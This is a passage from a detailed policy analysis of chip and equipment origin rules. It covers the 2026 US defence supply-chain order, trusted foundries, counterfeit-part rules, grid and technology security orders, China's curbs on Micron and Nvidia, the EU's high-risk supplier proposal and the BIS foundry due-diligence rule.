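The council could remove the difference by applying the Part 40 standard to chips as well. This would be cheaper, but the unidentified chip would get through because the reseller could stop after searching its own files. The council may also lack the authority to do this, since its chip notice says that Section 5949 itself requires subcontractors to certify. Extending the stricter chip standard to every ban would instead create much more paperwork for contractors that the rewrite is supposed to help.

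The council is also rewriting the rulebook that the chip rule would amend. The February draft would change Parts 9, 12 and 13, among others, and in September the council proposed new versions of all three. By then it had proposed eight of the twelve rules in the rewrite, with no dates for the final versions of the September batch, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). If the rewrite also delays the chip rule, contractors may have only a few months between seeing the final text and having to certify under it.

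## The 2026 executive order on tracing defence supply chains

In February 2026, the FAR Council drafted a government-wide chip ban but chose not to require contractors to provide a hardware bill of materials. On 20 July 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14415, which directs the Department of War to require one for its national-security purchases, with every part traced back to raw materials. The White House's *Securing America's Defense Supply Chains and Ensuring Domestic Acquisition of Critical Materials* gives the full text.

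White House adviser Peter Navarro argued that the Pentagon needs to know before a war starts whether its missiles depend on foreign-controlled suppliers. "This is not paperwork. It is battlefield preparation," he told reporters, according to *New executive order tightens defense supply chain waiver rules* (Renshaw, 2026). Contractors don't have to file anything new yet, because the department must first write the rules.

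### What contractors would have to do

The rules must require prime contractors and subcontractors "at any tier" to map their critical supply chains. These chains include every supplier of goods, materials, software or services essential to what a contract delivers, or to its security or resilience. The Secretary of War decides which purchases are closely enough tied to national security to be covered.

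For those purchases, contractors must submit a complete indentured bill of materials that traces every part back to the origin of its raw materials. The order defines this document as information collected during design, development and "initial fielding", including data on maintenance, reliability and cost. Under that wording, a contractor might not have to record a chip that a repair depot installed in a radar ten years after delivery.

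Contractors must also vet every supplier in a critical supply chain for at least three kinds of risk: financial trouble, foreign control, and limited capacity or dependence on a single source. They would have 15 days after finishing the vetting to report significant risks and 45 days to submit a plan to fix them. Counterfeiting and tampering are not on the list, although the department can add to it.

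The order defines an "unreliable foreign supplier" as anyone owned, controlled or influenced by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or another country that the Secretary designates. A foreign interest controls a company if it has the power to direct the company's management or operations in a way that could expose information or harm national-security contracts, even if it has never used that power. The order sets no ownership percentage (Sopcisak, Leibham and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Defense Supply Chains, Critical Materials*).

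Nexperia, the Dutch chipmaker, would be a hard case because a Chinese company owns it but a Dutch court has taken control away from the owner. The ownership test might not require anyone to replace Samsung memory made in China, because Samsung is Korean, but Beijing could block its export.

Another pending defence rule is narrower. In May 2026 the department proposed reviews of foreign ownership for contracts above $5 million, but generally excluded commercial products, according to Bradley's *Unclassified Defense Contractors*. The July order has no such exclusion, so its tracing rules could cover an ordinary catalogue chip that the May proposal would not.

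### What applies now

Most of the dates below come from the calculations of Sopcisak and colleagues, who count the order's deadlines from the day Trump signed it.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | A department strategy for testing and approving new suppliers faster |
| 1 January 2027 | Limits on waivers begin; an older amendment also extends the materials ban to mining, refining and separation |
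| 16 January 2027 | The tracing policy, and the first steps towards rules on replacing suppliers |
| Up to 90 days after the tracing policy | Tracing regulations, so 16 April 2027 if the policy arrives on its last permitted day |
| 18 December 2027 | Gallium and germanium join the banned materials |

As of early December 2026, the order binds the Secretary but gives contractors no new duties. Contractors must still comply with a statute on magnets and metals that already applied to them before July.

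Less may happen in April 2027 than the table suggests. The order directs the Secretary to "promulgate" the tracing regulations within 90 days, but also calls them "proposed regulations". If these are only drafts for public comment, contractors may not have to comply until much later. The Secretary must start work on the replacement rules by mid-January but has no deadline for finishing them.

### Where chips come in

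The order never mentions chips or semiconductors. Whether it affects them depends on the section.

The waiver limits concern 10 U.S.C. 4872, which applies regardless of who made a chip. It stops the department from buying certain materials from the same four countries, or finished products that contain them. The law currently covers samarium-cobalt and neodymium-iron-boron magnets, some forms of tungsten, tantalum metals and alloys, and molybdenum, according to PolicyRisk's copy of the statute, *Acquisition of Sensitive Materials From Non-allied Foreign Nations*. From January, a contractor that wants a waiver will usually need an approved plan that names the banned source, documents its search for another one and sets a timetable for the change.

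The statute also exempts electronic devices. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2019) defines these as items that work by controlling the flow of electrons in circuits, which includes chips, circuit boards and probably much of a radar. However, according to the Pentagon guidance *PGI 225.7018-3 Exceptions*, a samarium-cobalt magnet inside an exempt device still falls under a separate law on specialty metals, whose own exemption for electronic components leaves out high-performance magnets.

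The order tells the Secretary to review how the department applies the electronics exemption and to make sure it meets current security needs. It sets no deadline for this review. The Secretary cannot abolish an exemption that Congress wrote, but he could narrow the department's definition. He could also exclude a particular device if a board that advises on strategic materials recommends it and he finds that a domestic supply of the device is critical to national security.

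Even without the exemption, section 4872 would be a poor tool for controlling chips. Many chips contain a thin layer of tantalum beneath their copper wiring, so the department might have to ask where the tantalum came from. It might then reject an American chip because its tantalum was Chinese, but it would probably accept a CXMT memory chip made with Japanese tantalum.

The tracing and replacement duties matter much more for chips. Mondaq's *Executive Order Tightens Covered-Materials Waivers And Expands Defense Supply-Chain Due Diligence* emphasises that neither is limited to metals and magnets. The bill of materials must list all components, including every chip. The replacement duty covers "material or components" from an unreliable foreign supplier in existing purchases that the Secretary selects. The contractor must find another source as soon as possible, unless none is available, and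 the department can consider ending the contract if the contractor fails to do so. These duties don't depend on section 4872, so the electronics exemption doesn't appear to protect chips from them.

A CXMT chip in a selected weapon would therefore be a clear candidate for replacement. It is less clear whether the order covers a CXMT chip sold by an American distributor, because it does not specify whether "supplied by" refers to the seller or the manufacturer. If it means the manufacturer, the ownership test could cover many more Chinese chipmakers than the three that Congress named in its purchasing ban.

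Section 4873 of the same title comes closer to regulating chips directly. From 1 January 2027, it bars the department from acquiring certain circuit boards from the four countries, including boards with chips already attached. In July the department asked for comments on a rule for these boards that emphasises manufacturing traceability, according to *War Department Seeks Input on DFARS Rule for Printed Circuit Boards* (Jamison, 2026). But the ban depends on the board's origin, so a board assembled in Mexico could still carry Chinese chips.

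### Trusted foundries

The department has tried to control the origin of its chips before. In the early 2000s it worried that chip production was moving abroad, and in 2004 it began paying IBM to make sensitive chips at secure American plants. It later set up an accreditation scheme that also covered designers, packaging companies and test houses. Accredited suppliers must record who has had custody of the chips and protect the chips against tampering and copying.

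Accreditation is a much stronger check than a supplier's certificate, because the government approves the plant before it makes the chip. But the department generally requires accredited suppliers only for chips made specially for military use. It cannot expect Samsung or Micron to run their ordinary memory plants this way, since the US military buys only around 1% of the world's chips.

The scheme also depended on very few companies. In 2015 IBM handed its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by an Abu Dhabi state investment fund. GAO had warned that year that the department's access to advanced trusted chips was uncertain after more than a decade of relying on one company. The plants stayed in the United States, but their new owner had other priorities, and in 2018 it gave up developing 7-nanometre chips, the generation TSMC was then bringing to market.

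The department has since put more effort into testing chips and gathering evidence about how they were made, so that it can use commercial factories it does not control. It still uses the accredited plants, and in 2023 it signed a ten-year agreement with GlobalFoundries worth up to $3.1 billion. Trusted foundries have worked reasonably well for small numbers of special chips, but they never gave the department a secure source of the most advanced ones.

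The transfer to an Abu Dhabi owner was the sort of change that worried officials, but the United Arab Emirates is not one of the four countries listed in the July order. GlobalFoundries would not count as unreliable unless the Secretary designated the UAE.

### The rules on counterfeit parts

The other earlier method relied on contractors. Congress passed a law on counterfeit electronic parts in December 2011, after the Senate inquiry's main hearing. From 2014, defence contractors, mainly large ones, had to run systems to detect and avoid fakes, with staff training, inspections and reports to the government. They generally could not charge the government for replacing a counterfeit part.

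A second rule, from 2016, requires contractors to buy parts that are still in production or in stock from the original manufacturer, an authorised dealer, or a seller that buys only from those two. If they can't, they may use another supplier that they have approved, but they become responsible for the part's authenticity. They must also have a way to track parts from the original manufacturer to delivery, and must inspect and test any part they can't trace.

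These rules are more modest than the July order in two useful ways. They require tracing only as far back as the chip's manufacturer, not to the source of its silicon. They also set out what a contractor should do when records are missing, whereas the order calls for a "complete" bill of materials and makes no provision for a supplier that doesn't know or won't answer.

It is uncertain whether the counterfeit rules worked. GAO counted 526 reports of suspect parts in the government's shared database for the 2011 to 2015 fiscal years, or about 105 a year. Companies and agencies had filed 271 in 2009 and 2010 combined, or about 135 a year. The decline could mean that contractors bought fewer fakes, or that they reported fewer of those they found. Those five years also came before the 2016 rule on where to buy parts. The Senate inquiry found far more cases than the database held, so the number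 of reports isn't enough to tell whether the rules worked.

### What one radar would require

Many modern military radars steer their beams electronically, using an array of small modules that each send and receive signals. An indentured bill of materials for such a radar would follow one amplifier chip down through these levels:

| Level | Item | Who probably knows its source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Radar | Prime contractor |
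| 2 | Antenna array | Prime contractor or a subcontractor |
| 3 | Transmit and receive module | Module maker |
| 4 | Amplifier chip | Chip company and its foundry |
| 5 | Wafer with a gallium nitride layer | Wafer supplier |
| 6 | Gallium metal | Refiner |
| 7 | Aluminium ore, from which refiners recover gallium | Refiner, perhaps |

Suppose the radar has 2,000 modules with five chips each, and another 2,000 chips in its processors and power supplies, for a total of 12,000. Many of these chips are the same part. If there are 400 different parts with an average of 1.5 approved manufacturers each, the contractor has 600 chip sources to document. Listing the designer, wafer plant, packaging site, test site and owner for each source would take 3,000 answers.

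Tracing raw materials would add far more work. If each chip source involves ten materials, and each must be traced through a mine, a refiner and a materials company, the contractor needs another 18,000 answers. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a rule could require far more information about copper and gold than about who made the chips.

The order leaves the format to the department, which could make this much easier by letting foundries answer once for each plant, since a foundry buys the same copper for all its customers' chips. If the 600 sources used 60 plants between them, the 18,000 answers would fall to 1,800.

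Few lists of this size would be free of errors. If the contractor identified the manufacturer correctly for 99% of the 600 sources, about six would be wrong on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of no errors would be about one in 400. Checking the list against the radar itself would be even harder, because the list wouldn't show which approved manufacturer's chip was in a particular module.

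China produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium, so tracing this radar's supply chain back to the gallium refinery might reveal a serious dependence on China, even though the chip has an American brand. The department would still need another refinery before it could reduce that dependence. If no other refinery could supply the gallium, the contractor could probably use the exception for parts and materials with no alternative source.

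### Objections and what the order does about them

#### Alternatives may not exist

The Aerospace Industries Association's *AIA Responds to Executive Order on Defense Supply Chain* warned that the order would "impede" its own goals because some minerals have no adequate domestic source. The association's October report, based on a member survey, forecasts little new American capacity for aerospace-grade magnets before 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *Defense firms warn of Jan. 1 rare-earth magnet ban shortfall* (2026). Approving the new material for weapons usually takes another 12 to 24 months. The association also complained that, as of September, the department had published no template for the waiver plans required from January.

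Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, suggested that companies with genuine gaps would get time. "It's about the plan," he said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon willing to work with industry over critical mineral EO concerns* (2026). This is consistent with the order, which allows waivers with an approved plan.

This objection is weaker for ordinary memory chips, because a contractor can buy from Micron instead of CXMT. The contractor still has to test the replacement, which can take a long time in a weapon designed around a particular part.

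#### Small firms may not be able to cope

The order requires the regulations to "seek to ensure" that small businesses, new entrants and companies outside the traditional defence industry can comply without undue burden, but Mondaq notes that this is not an exemption. The order doesn't specify who pays. Sopcisak and colleagues explain that a contractor with a fixed-price contract generally bears any extra costs unless the contract lets it claim them back. An April 2026 executive order made fixed-price contracts the default, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing*, so many suppliers could have to pay for their own tracing.

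The department has been inconsistent about paperwork. In a September memo, it promised to cut accounting burdens for commercial companies and newcomers. But in an August memo, it told officials to seek cost data from every tier of the supply chain on commercial contracts worth at least $10 million. David Berteau, a former Pentagon acquisition official, said the department is telling industry through its recent memos that it isn't trusted, according to Federal News Network's *Three initiatives causing industry new concerns about DoD acquisition reforms* (2026).

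A small module maker that buys 200 kinds of chip from distributors has little influence over the chip companies. The department could help most simply by collecting each manufacturer's answers once and letting every contractor use them. The FAR Council's draft chip ban mentions a possible public list of companies that have certified their products, but the July order does not.

#### Suppliers may have to reveal trade secrets

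A full bill of materials could show competitors how a product works and what it costs to make. The order lets the department share one with outside contractors who advise it, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", provided they need it for that work and protect it from unauthorised use. This protection is limited because the advisers may work for companies that also compete for defence contracts.

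The order also leaves open whether a subcontractor could send its list straight to the government. A subcontractor that had to send its list through the prime contractor might reveal its suppliers to a customer that could then buy from them directly. The regulations could prevent this by letting each company submit its own part of the list. This protection seems more important than the rules for advisers, since suppliers that fear losing business have a reason to give vague answers.

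Legal liability may have a similar effect. Contractors that knowingly give false information to get paid can owe three times the government's losses. An honest company has less to fear, but its lawyers may still prefer a narrow statement about its direct suppliers to a confident one about which mine its minerals came from. Sidley's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Enhancing Minerals Provenance and Diligence Requirements* advises companies to consider how they will judge whether their evidence is good enough.

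#### The maps would be valuable to spies

SecurityWeek's *Trump Orders Defense Contractors to Map Software, Suppliers Across Critical Supply Chains* warns that a database of weapons, suppliers and bottlenecks would be a target. A foreign government could use it to find the one factory that several missiles depend on, then hack it, buy it or block its exports. China's block on Nexperia's exports shows how much damage cutting off a single packaging plant can cause.

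The order does little to address this concern. It lets the Secretary put sensitive material in a classified annex, but only for his own progress reports. It requires contractors' corrective plans to be kept confidential and outside advisers to protect proprietary information, but it sets no encryption or access standards for the bills of materials. It also directs the department to use tools including AI to look for weak points across supply chains, which is easier if all the data is in one place.

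The department could reduce the danger by classifying the combined maps, or by leaving detailed records with suppliers and requesting them when needed. The second option would give a thief less from any one break-in, but officials would need suppliers to answer quickly in a crisis, when a foreign-owned supplier might have reason not to.

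## Origin rules for power grids, telecoms and data centres

A company that finds the defence rules too burdensome can stop selling to the Department of War, but it cannot avoid other origin rules that way, because they let a government block equipment that utilities, phone companies and cloud providers buy with their own money.

The United States bases its origin rules for power grids, telecoms and data centres mostly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the President can block transactions in property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest.

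### The 2019 order on foreign technology

President Trump signed Executive Order 13873 on 15 May 2019. According to the text, the White House's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2019), it covers any product or service mainly intended for processing, storing or sending data. That includes servers, routers and software as well as chips. The Secretary of Commerce has to make two findings before the order prohibits anything:

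- A company that a foreign adversary owns, controls, directs or has jurisdiction over designed, developed, made or supplied the product.
- The transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.

The word "jurisdiction" makes the ownership finding broad. Samsung is Korean, but its memory plant in China operates under Chinese law, so memory from that plant might qualify. A processor from a Chinese designer would qualify even if TSMC made it in Taiwan and customs treated it as Taiwanese. The order would cover a large share of the electronics in American shops if it did not also require a risk finding.

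The order leaves it to the Commerce Department to name adversaries, and the department's list has included China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

### Commerce's reviews under the order

The order gave Commerce 150 days, until October 2019, to publish rules. Commerce published an interim final rule on how to review transactions in January 2021, and the final version took effect on 4 February 2025, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Commerce Issues Final ICTS Rule, Takes Steps to Implement the Program* (2025). Commerce did not set up an office to run the reviews until March 2022.

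That office issued its first ban in June 2024, five years after the order. The ban stopped the US subsidiary of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software in the United States or updating customers' existing copies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) assesses whether the order covers the transactions and whether they pose an unacceptable risk. Kaspersky was a fairly easy case, since the company is subject to Russian law and antivirus software needs deep access to the computer it protects.

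In January 2025 Commerce went from restricting single companies to restricting a whole class of goods. It banned the sale or import of internet-connected cars that contain certain hardware or software with Chinese or Russian links. Carmakers have to declare that their vehicles comply, so they must find out who supplied those parts.

By February 2026, the Trump administration had shelved planned restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment to US data centres, according to the Reuters report *Trump pauses China tech curbs ahead of Xi summit* (Alper, 2026). It had also paused a ban on China Telecom's US operations, along with proposed bans on TP-Link routers and Chinese electric trucks. TP-Link denies that it is under foreign control or poses a security risk.

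Alper's unnamed sources linked the pause to the trade truce that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in October 2025. Two of them said managers then told the reviewing staff to "focus on Iran and Russia". Commerce responded that it was actively using its powers against foreign technology risks. David Feith, a former Trump official, warned that American data centres could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty".

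The sources' account is credible because a discretionary power is easy to give up in negotiations. The 2019 order does not require Commerce to review any particular product, and China could threaten to restrict rare-earth minerals in return. A purchasing ban that Congress wrote, such as Section 889 on Huawei and ZTE equipment, is much harder to set aside before a summit.

### The grid order of 2020

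Trump issued a similar order for the electricity grid on 1 May 2020. It let the Energy Department block equipment linked to foreign adversaries, again without naming those adversaries, as MeriTalk's *White House EO Aims to Ban ‘Foreign Adversary’-Made Grid Equipment* noted.

The order had little effect. The department's main action was a December 2020 ban on certain Chinese-made equipment serving critical defence facilities. The Biden administration revoked that ban in April 2021, asked the public for ideas about future restrictions and eventually let the emergency lapse without making any rules, according to National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026). A utility that rushed to replace its Chinese transformers in 2020 would have spent money on something the law never ended up requiring.

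### The grid order of August 2026

Trump declared a new emergency over the US bulk-power system on 26 August 2026 (order 14421 in the Federal Register, though some law firms call it 14420). The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) argues mainly that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors" and that a trade dispute could cut off its supply. The supply argument has more evidence behind it, since an Energy Department inspection had found no definitive evidence of malicious radios in Chinese inverters.

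The order covers acquiring, importing, transferring or installing foreign-produced equipment for the bulk-power system, which includes power stations and high-voltage transmission but not local distribution. As in 2019, nothing is illegal until an official makes both an ownership finding and a risk finding. That official is now the Secretary of Energy, who must work with the White House budget office and consult the Secretary of War and others.

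The ownership finding concerns any "Covered Foreign Entity", which means a country under a US arms embargo or sanctions regime specified in the arms-export rules, anyone such a country owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, and any other country or person the Secretary designates. China is under such an embargo. The Secretary can make the finding about a critical component, firmware or remote-access service, so a German inverter could fail the ownership test because it contains a Chinese control chip.

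The order also lets the Secretary:

- approve a blocked purchase if the buyer takes agreed precautions;
- publish a list of pre-approved equipment and suppliers;
- make owners monitor, isolate, disconnect or replace equipment they installed before the order.

Before requiring an owner to isolate, disconnect, replace or remove equipment, the Secretary must consider the effect on reliability and whether secure replacements are available.

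A court may reject the department's power over old equipment. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) applies to property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, and a utility that bought a transformer outright ten years ago may be its only owner. The question is unresolved, according to an article in the National Law Review. The department would probably have a stronger case if the Chinese manufacturer still had a maintenance contract or remote access, because the manufacturer would then have a continuing connection to the equipment.

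The legal basis for blocking new purchases is stronger. The Supreme Court ruled earlier in 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, but the act expressly allows the President to block transactions and imports, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026).

#### A gap in the definition

The order defines "foreign-produced" as "not manufactured, produced, or assembled in the United States". Read literally, this definition excludes an inverter that a Chinese-owned factory in Texas assembles from Chinese circuit boards, so the ban on new purchases would not apply to it. US customs, by contrast, usually does not consider simple assembly enough to change a product's origin.

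The White House's 2020 *Executive Order on Securing the United States Bulk-Power System* applied to "any" bulk-power equipment, wherever the maker assembled it, so it did not have this gap. The 2026 order covers more kinds of equipment but may be easier to avoid. The Energy Department has asked the public how it should apply the definition, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026).

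#### What applies in December 2026

Under the order, a purchase is legal until the Secretary makes both findings about it. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, describes the order in roughly the opposite way, as a ban on imports with case-by-case exceptions.

Buyers still have reason to be careful now, because the Secretary's findings can apply to any transaction that began after 26 August. A developer who ordered Chinese batteries in October could learn months later that it is not allowed to install them.

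The Energy Department took public comments until 9 October. The order requires it to publish rules "as needed" by 24 December, and as of early December it does not appear to have done so. It also has until 22 February 2027 to recommend changes to federal purchasing rules that would favour American-made energy equipment. Those dates may slip, as Commerce's did after 2019, and the order gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce them.

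### What the grid order means for a data centre

The order cites AI and data centres as reasons why a power failure would now do more damage. It covers much of the equipment that keeps servers and GPUs running, but not the servers and GPUs themselves.

A large AI data centre might connect to a 138-kilovolt transmission line through its own substation. The order covers lines of 69 kilovolts and above and lists substation transformers, so it probably covers the data centre's main transformers. It also lists battery storage and grid-connected inverters.

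It is less clear whether the order covers data centres' backup generators and uninterruptible power supplies (batteries that carry the load for the few minutes until the generators start). The order lists both, but only as items used in the bulk-power system's "substations, control rooms, or power generating stations". A diesel generator behind a data hall may be in none of those. The Energy Department's rules will have to settle this, and the answer affects nearly every data centre in the country.

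If the rules do cover this equipment, buyers will need to know more than the manufacturer's name. Mondaq's *New Restrictions On Foreign-Sourced Power Equipment* (2026) advises them to prepare to show where components and software came from, and says manufacturers may have to provide certificates. A battery system includes a management computer, communications hardware and an update service, and a different company may supply each. Manufacturers have already complained that the origin of software and digital products can be hard to determine, according to Walton's *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* (2026).

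*Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that industry groups support protecting the grid but object to restricting equipment by where it comes from instead of what it can do. Their objection has merit on remote control, because a foreign transformer with no network connection cannot receive remote commands, while an American inverter with a badly protected update server might be dangerous. It is weaker on supply, because a utility's access to spare parts during a trade dispute depends on where they are made. The order's risk finding allows for both concerns, so the department could treat connected devices more strictly than unconnected ones.

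### China's restrictions on Micron and Nvidia

China also uses security reviews to control what private operators buy. The Cyberspace Administration of China opened a review of the American memory maker Micron in March 2023, less than six months after Washington imposed broad chip export controls on China. On 21 May the regulator announced that Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems and told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying them. These operators include telecoms, transport and finance companies.

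The regulator did not describe the problems. The restriction applied to Micron regardless of where its chips were made, and the company's packaging plant in the Chinese city of Xi'an did not exempt it. Micron estimated that the restriction put about half of its sales to companies based in China and Hong Kong at risk, equal to a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered.

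On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful AI chip designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely.

Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors for remote access or control, and a few days later its chief security officer published a longer denial that also ruled out kill switches. The Chinese regulator did not publish technical evidence with its summons. As with the American accusation about Chinese inverters, nobody has publicly shown a device with the hidden feature. The worry about future chips is more reasonable, since some members of Congress wanted to require tracking.

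In November 2025 Reuters reported a much broader restriction. According to its unnamed sources, Chinese officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide on projects further along case by case. Reuters could not establish whether the guidance applied nationwide.

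China's November policy treats an Nvidia GPU as foreign wherever TSMC makes it. In April, China's tariff advice had treated the same kind of chip as not American because its wafer came from Taiwan. The April definition suited the goal of keeping importers supplied, and the November definition suited that of creating customers for Chinese chip designers.

### The European proposal on high-risk suppliers

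The European Union has so far left these decisions mostly to its member countries. In 2020 they agreed on a voluntary "toolbox" of measures for 5G mobile networks, including limits on high-risk suppliers. By June 2023 only ten of the 27 countries had imposed such limits. That month the European Commission, the EU's executive body, said Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers.

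On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed making the restrictions compulsory through a new version of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Under the draft, the Commission could designate countries that pose a cybersecurity concern and then identify suppliers based in or controlled from them. Mobile operators would have 36 months after publication of the supplier list to remove those companies' equipment from the key parts of their networks. The Commission could also order restrictions in other critical sectors, such as energy. The draft does not name any country or company, though China and Huawei are the obvious candidates.

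Huawei objected that excluding suppliers by country of origin, without technical evidence, breaks the EU's principles of fairness and proportionality. The Commission's approach rests partly on factors that laboratory tests cannot measure, such as whether a government can force a company to help it. Testing the equipment would not resolve that concern, although a company's nationality does not show that its equipment is unsafe.

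The European Parliament and the member governments must both approve the proposal before it becomes law, and they can change it. EU laws of this size often take about two years, so the new rules probably do not bind any operator yet.

### How the three approaches compare

| Rule | What triggers exclusion | Proof asked |
|---|---|---|
| US technology order, 2019 | Link to a foreign adversary, plus a risk finding | Government makes the case; carmakers declare compliance |
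| US grid order, 2026 | Foreign production, link to a covered country or company, plus a risk finding | Not settled; probably certificates about components |
| China, Micron | The maker, after a security review | The review's evidence is secret |
| China, state-funded data centres | Any foreign AI chip | Unclear, as the guidance is unpublished |
| EU proposal, 2026 | Supplier's home country or owner | Government assesses the country; operators identify the equipment |

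The American orders allow a narrower exclusion than the European draft because officials must consider the risk of the transaction as well as the supplier's links. However, officials can find that a whole class of products poses a risk, as Commerce did for cars. China's data-centre guidance, if Reuters described it correctly, does not depend on risk.

None of these rules yet requires operators to have a complete record of a chip's history. Operators need to know who owns the supplier and sometimes where a critical component comes from. These requirements are closer to the FAR Council's chip ban than to the raw-material tracing in the July defence order. Chinese buyers have the simplest task because Micron and Nvidia products carry their makers' names.

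Replacement costs usually fall on the operator. The Micron decision stopped new purchases but did not require operators to remove old chips, so it cost them relatively little. Chinese data centres that had to remove foreign GPUs would have lost much more, although some local governments have offered cheaper electricity to sites with domestic chips. European mobile operators would have to pay for new equipment unless national governments helped.

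A 2020 US law set up an FCC programme to reimburse phone companies with up to 10 million customers for removing and replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress initially gave it $1.9 billion, but the approved costs came to almost $5 billion, and many rural companies had to wait until Congress authorised about $3 billion more in December 2024.

The 2026 grid order has no fund to compensate a utility that has to remove a Chinese transformer. In October the Energy Department offered up to $237 million to strengthen American supplies of grid equipment, according to Legal 500's *DOE Opens $237 Million Funding Opportunity For Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (2026). These grants are for refurbishing equipment and making new parts, not for compensating utilities, and recipients must pay at least half the cost of their projects.

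Utilities normally recover such costs through their customers' bills, with a regulator's approval. A bill that Congress passed and sent to Trump around the start of December would make large data centres pay the full added cost of serving them, according to Mintz's *Washington Update* (2026). Under that bill, if a new data centre needs a substation and the grid order rules out the cheapest transformer, the data centre would probably pay the extra cost. But if the Energy Department orders a utility to replace a transformer that has supplied a whole city for years, the city's residents would probably pay for most of the replacement.

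## Checks on who designed a chip before it is made

Before a foundry such as TSMC ships an advanced logic chip, a US export rule requires it to presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip unless the foundry has acceptable evidence about who designed it or how many transistors it contains. The rule applies at the foundry, whereas purchasing bans and tracing orders start with a finished product and work back to its makers. BIS, the US export-control agency, issued the rule in January 2025 and tightened it in November 2026.

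### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019. Suppliers generally need a US licence to send a listed company anything covered by US export law, which since 2020 has included chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan to Huawei's designs.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to study them, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC alerted the US government. Reuters then reported that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo said it had never had a business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 the US government added Sophgo to the Entity List.

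The scale is uncertain. In April 2025 Reuters quoted an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, that TSMC had made almost three million dies matching Sophgo's design. Reuters also cited unnamed sources who said TSMC could face a US penalty of $1 billion or more. But the central fact is much better established than in the Supermicro story, because TechInsights had the die in its laboratory. TSMC's records could have been accurate but misleading, since they would have shown an order from Sophgo.

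### Why a warning sign was not enough

Since October 2022, US rules have required a licence to export chips above certain performance thresholds to China. A foundry makes a customer's design and may not know how fast the finished chip will run, so in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a warning sign, called Red Flag 19, to help foundries spot orders for restricted chips. If a product had more than 50 billion transistors and contained high-bandwidth memory, the foundry had to investigate, whatever the customer said about its performance.

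When it issued the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained why its earlier approach hadn't worked well enough. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can also exceed the performance thresholds. A customer could order a die just under that count, then hire another company to package it into something more powerful. Contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file. The bureau had also seen "persistent efforts" to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

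BIS therefore chose two measures that would be harder for a dishonest customer to fake. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can check the number of transistors with the packaging company.

### Which chips the January 2025 rule covers

Companies had to comply with the rule from 31 January 2025. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) calls it the "Presumption rule", and other lawyers call it the Foundry Due Diligence rule.

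The rule covers logic chips, which process data instead of storing it, if the foundry makes them with a 16/14-nanometre or newer process. It also covers logic chips with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat. Many phone and laptop processors meet this description, so the rule applies to far more than AI chips.

A foundry or packaging company must presume that such a chip belongs in export category 3A090.a, which covers the most powerful data-centre chips. The category's main threshold is a total processing performance of 4,800, with a lower one for chips that have high performance for their area. The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies, so a distributor that later sells the same chip can classify it by its actual performance.

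### Evidence about the designer

A foundry can overcome the presumption with a statement from an approved designer that the chip is outside the restricted category. BIS began with 33 approved designers. The list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent company, as well as Boeing, Sony and the payments company Block.

Other designers can apply for approval from a committee of several US agencies, which considers each applicant's ownership, export-control record and ability to prevent diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China, aren't eligible, because BIS thinks they might come under "significant pressure" to mislead foundries. Approval is one of several kinds of trusted status in US chip policy.

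A foundry can also accept a statement from an authorised designer. This status is temporary and doesn't require the government's approval in advance. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, two US lists of partner countries. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be located in Macau or a D:5 country, and the designer must agree to give the foundry information for the foundry's reports to BIS.

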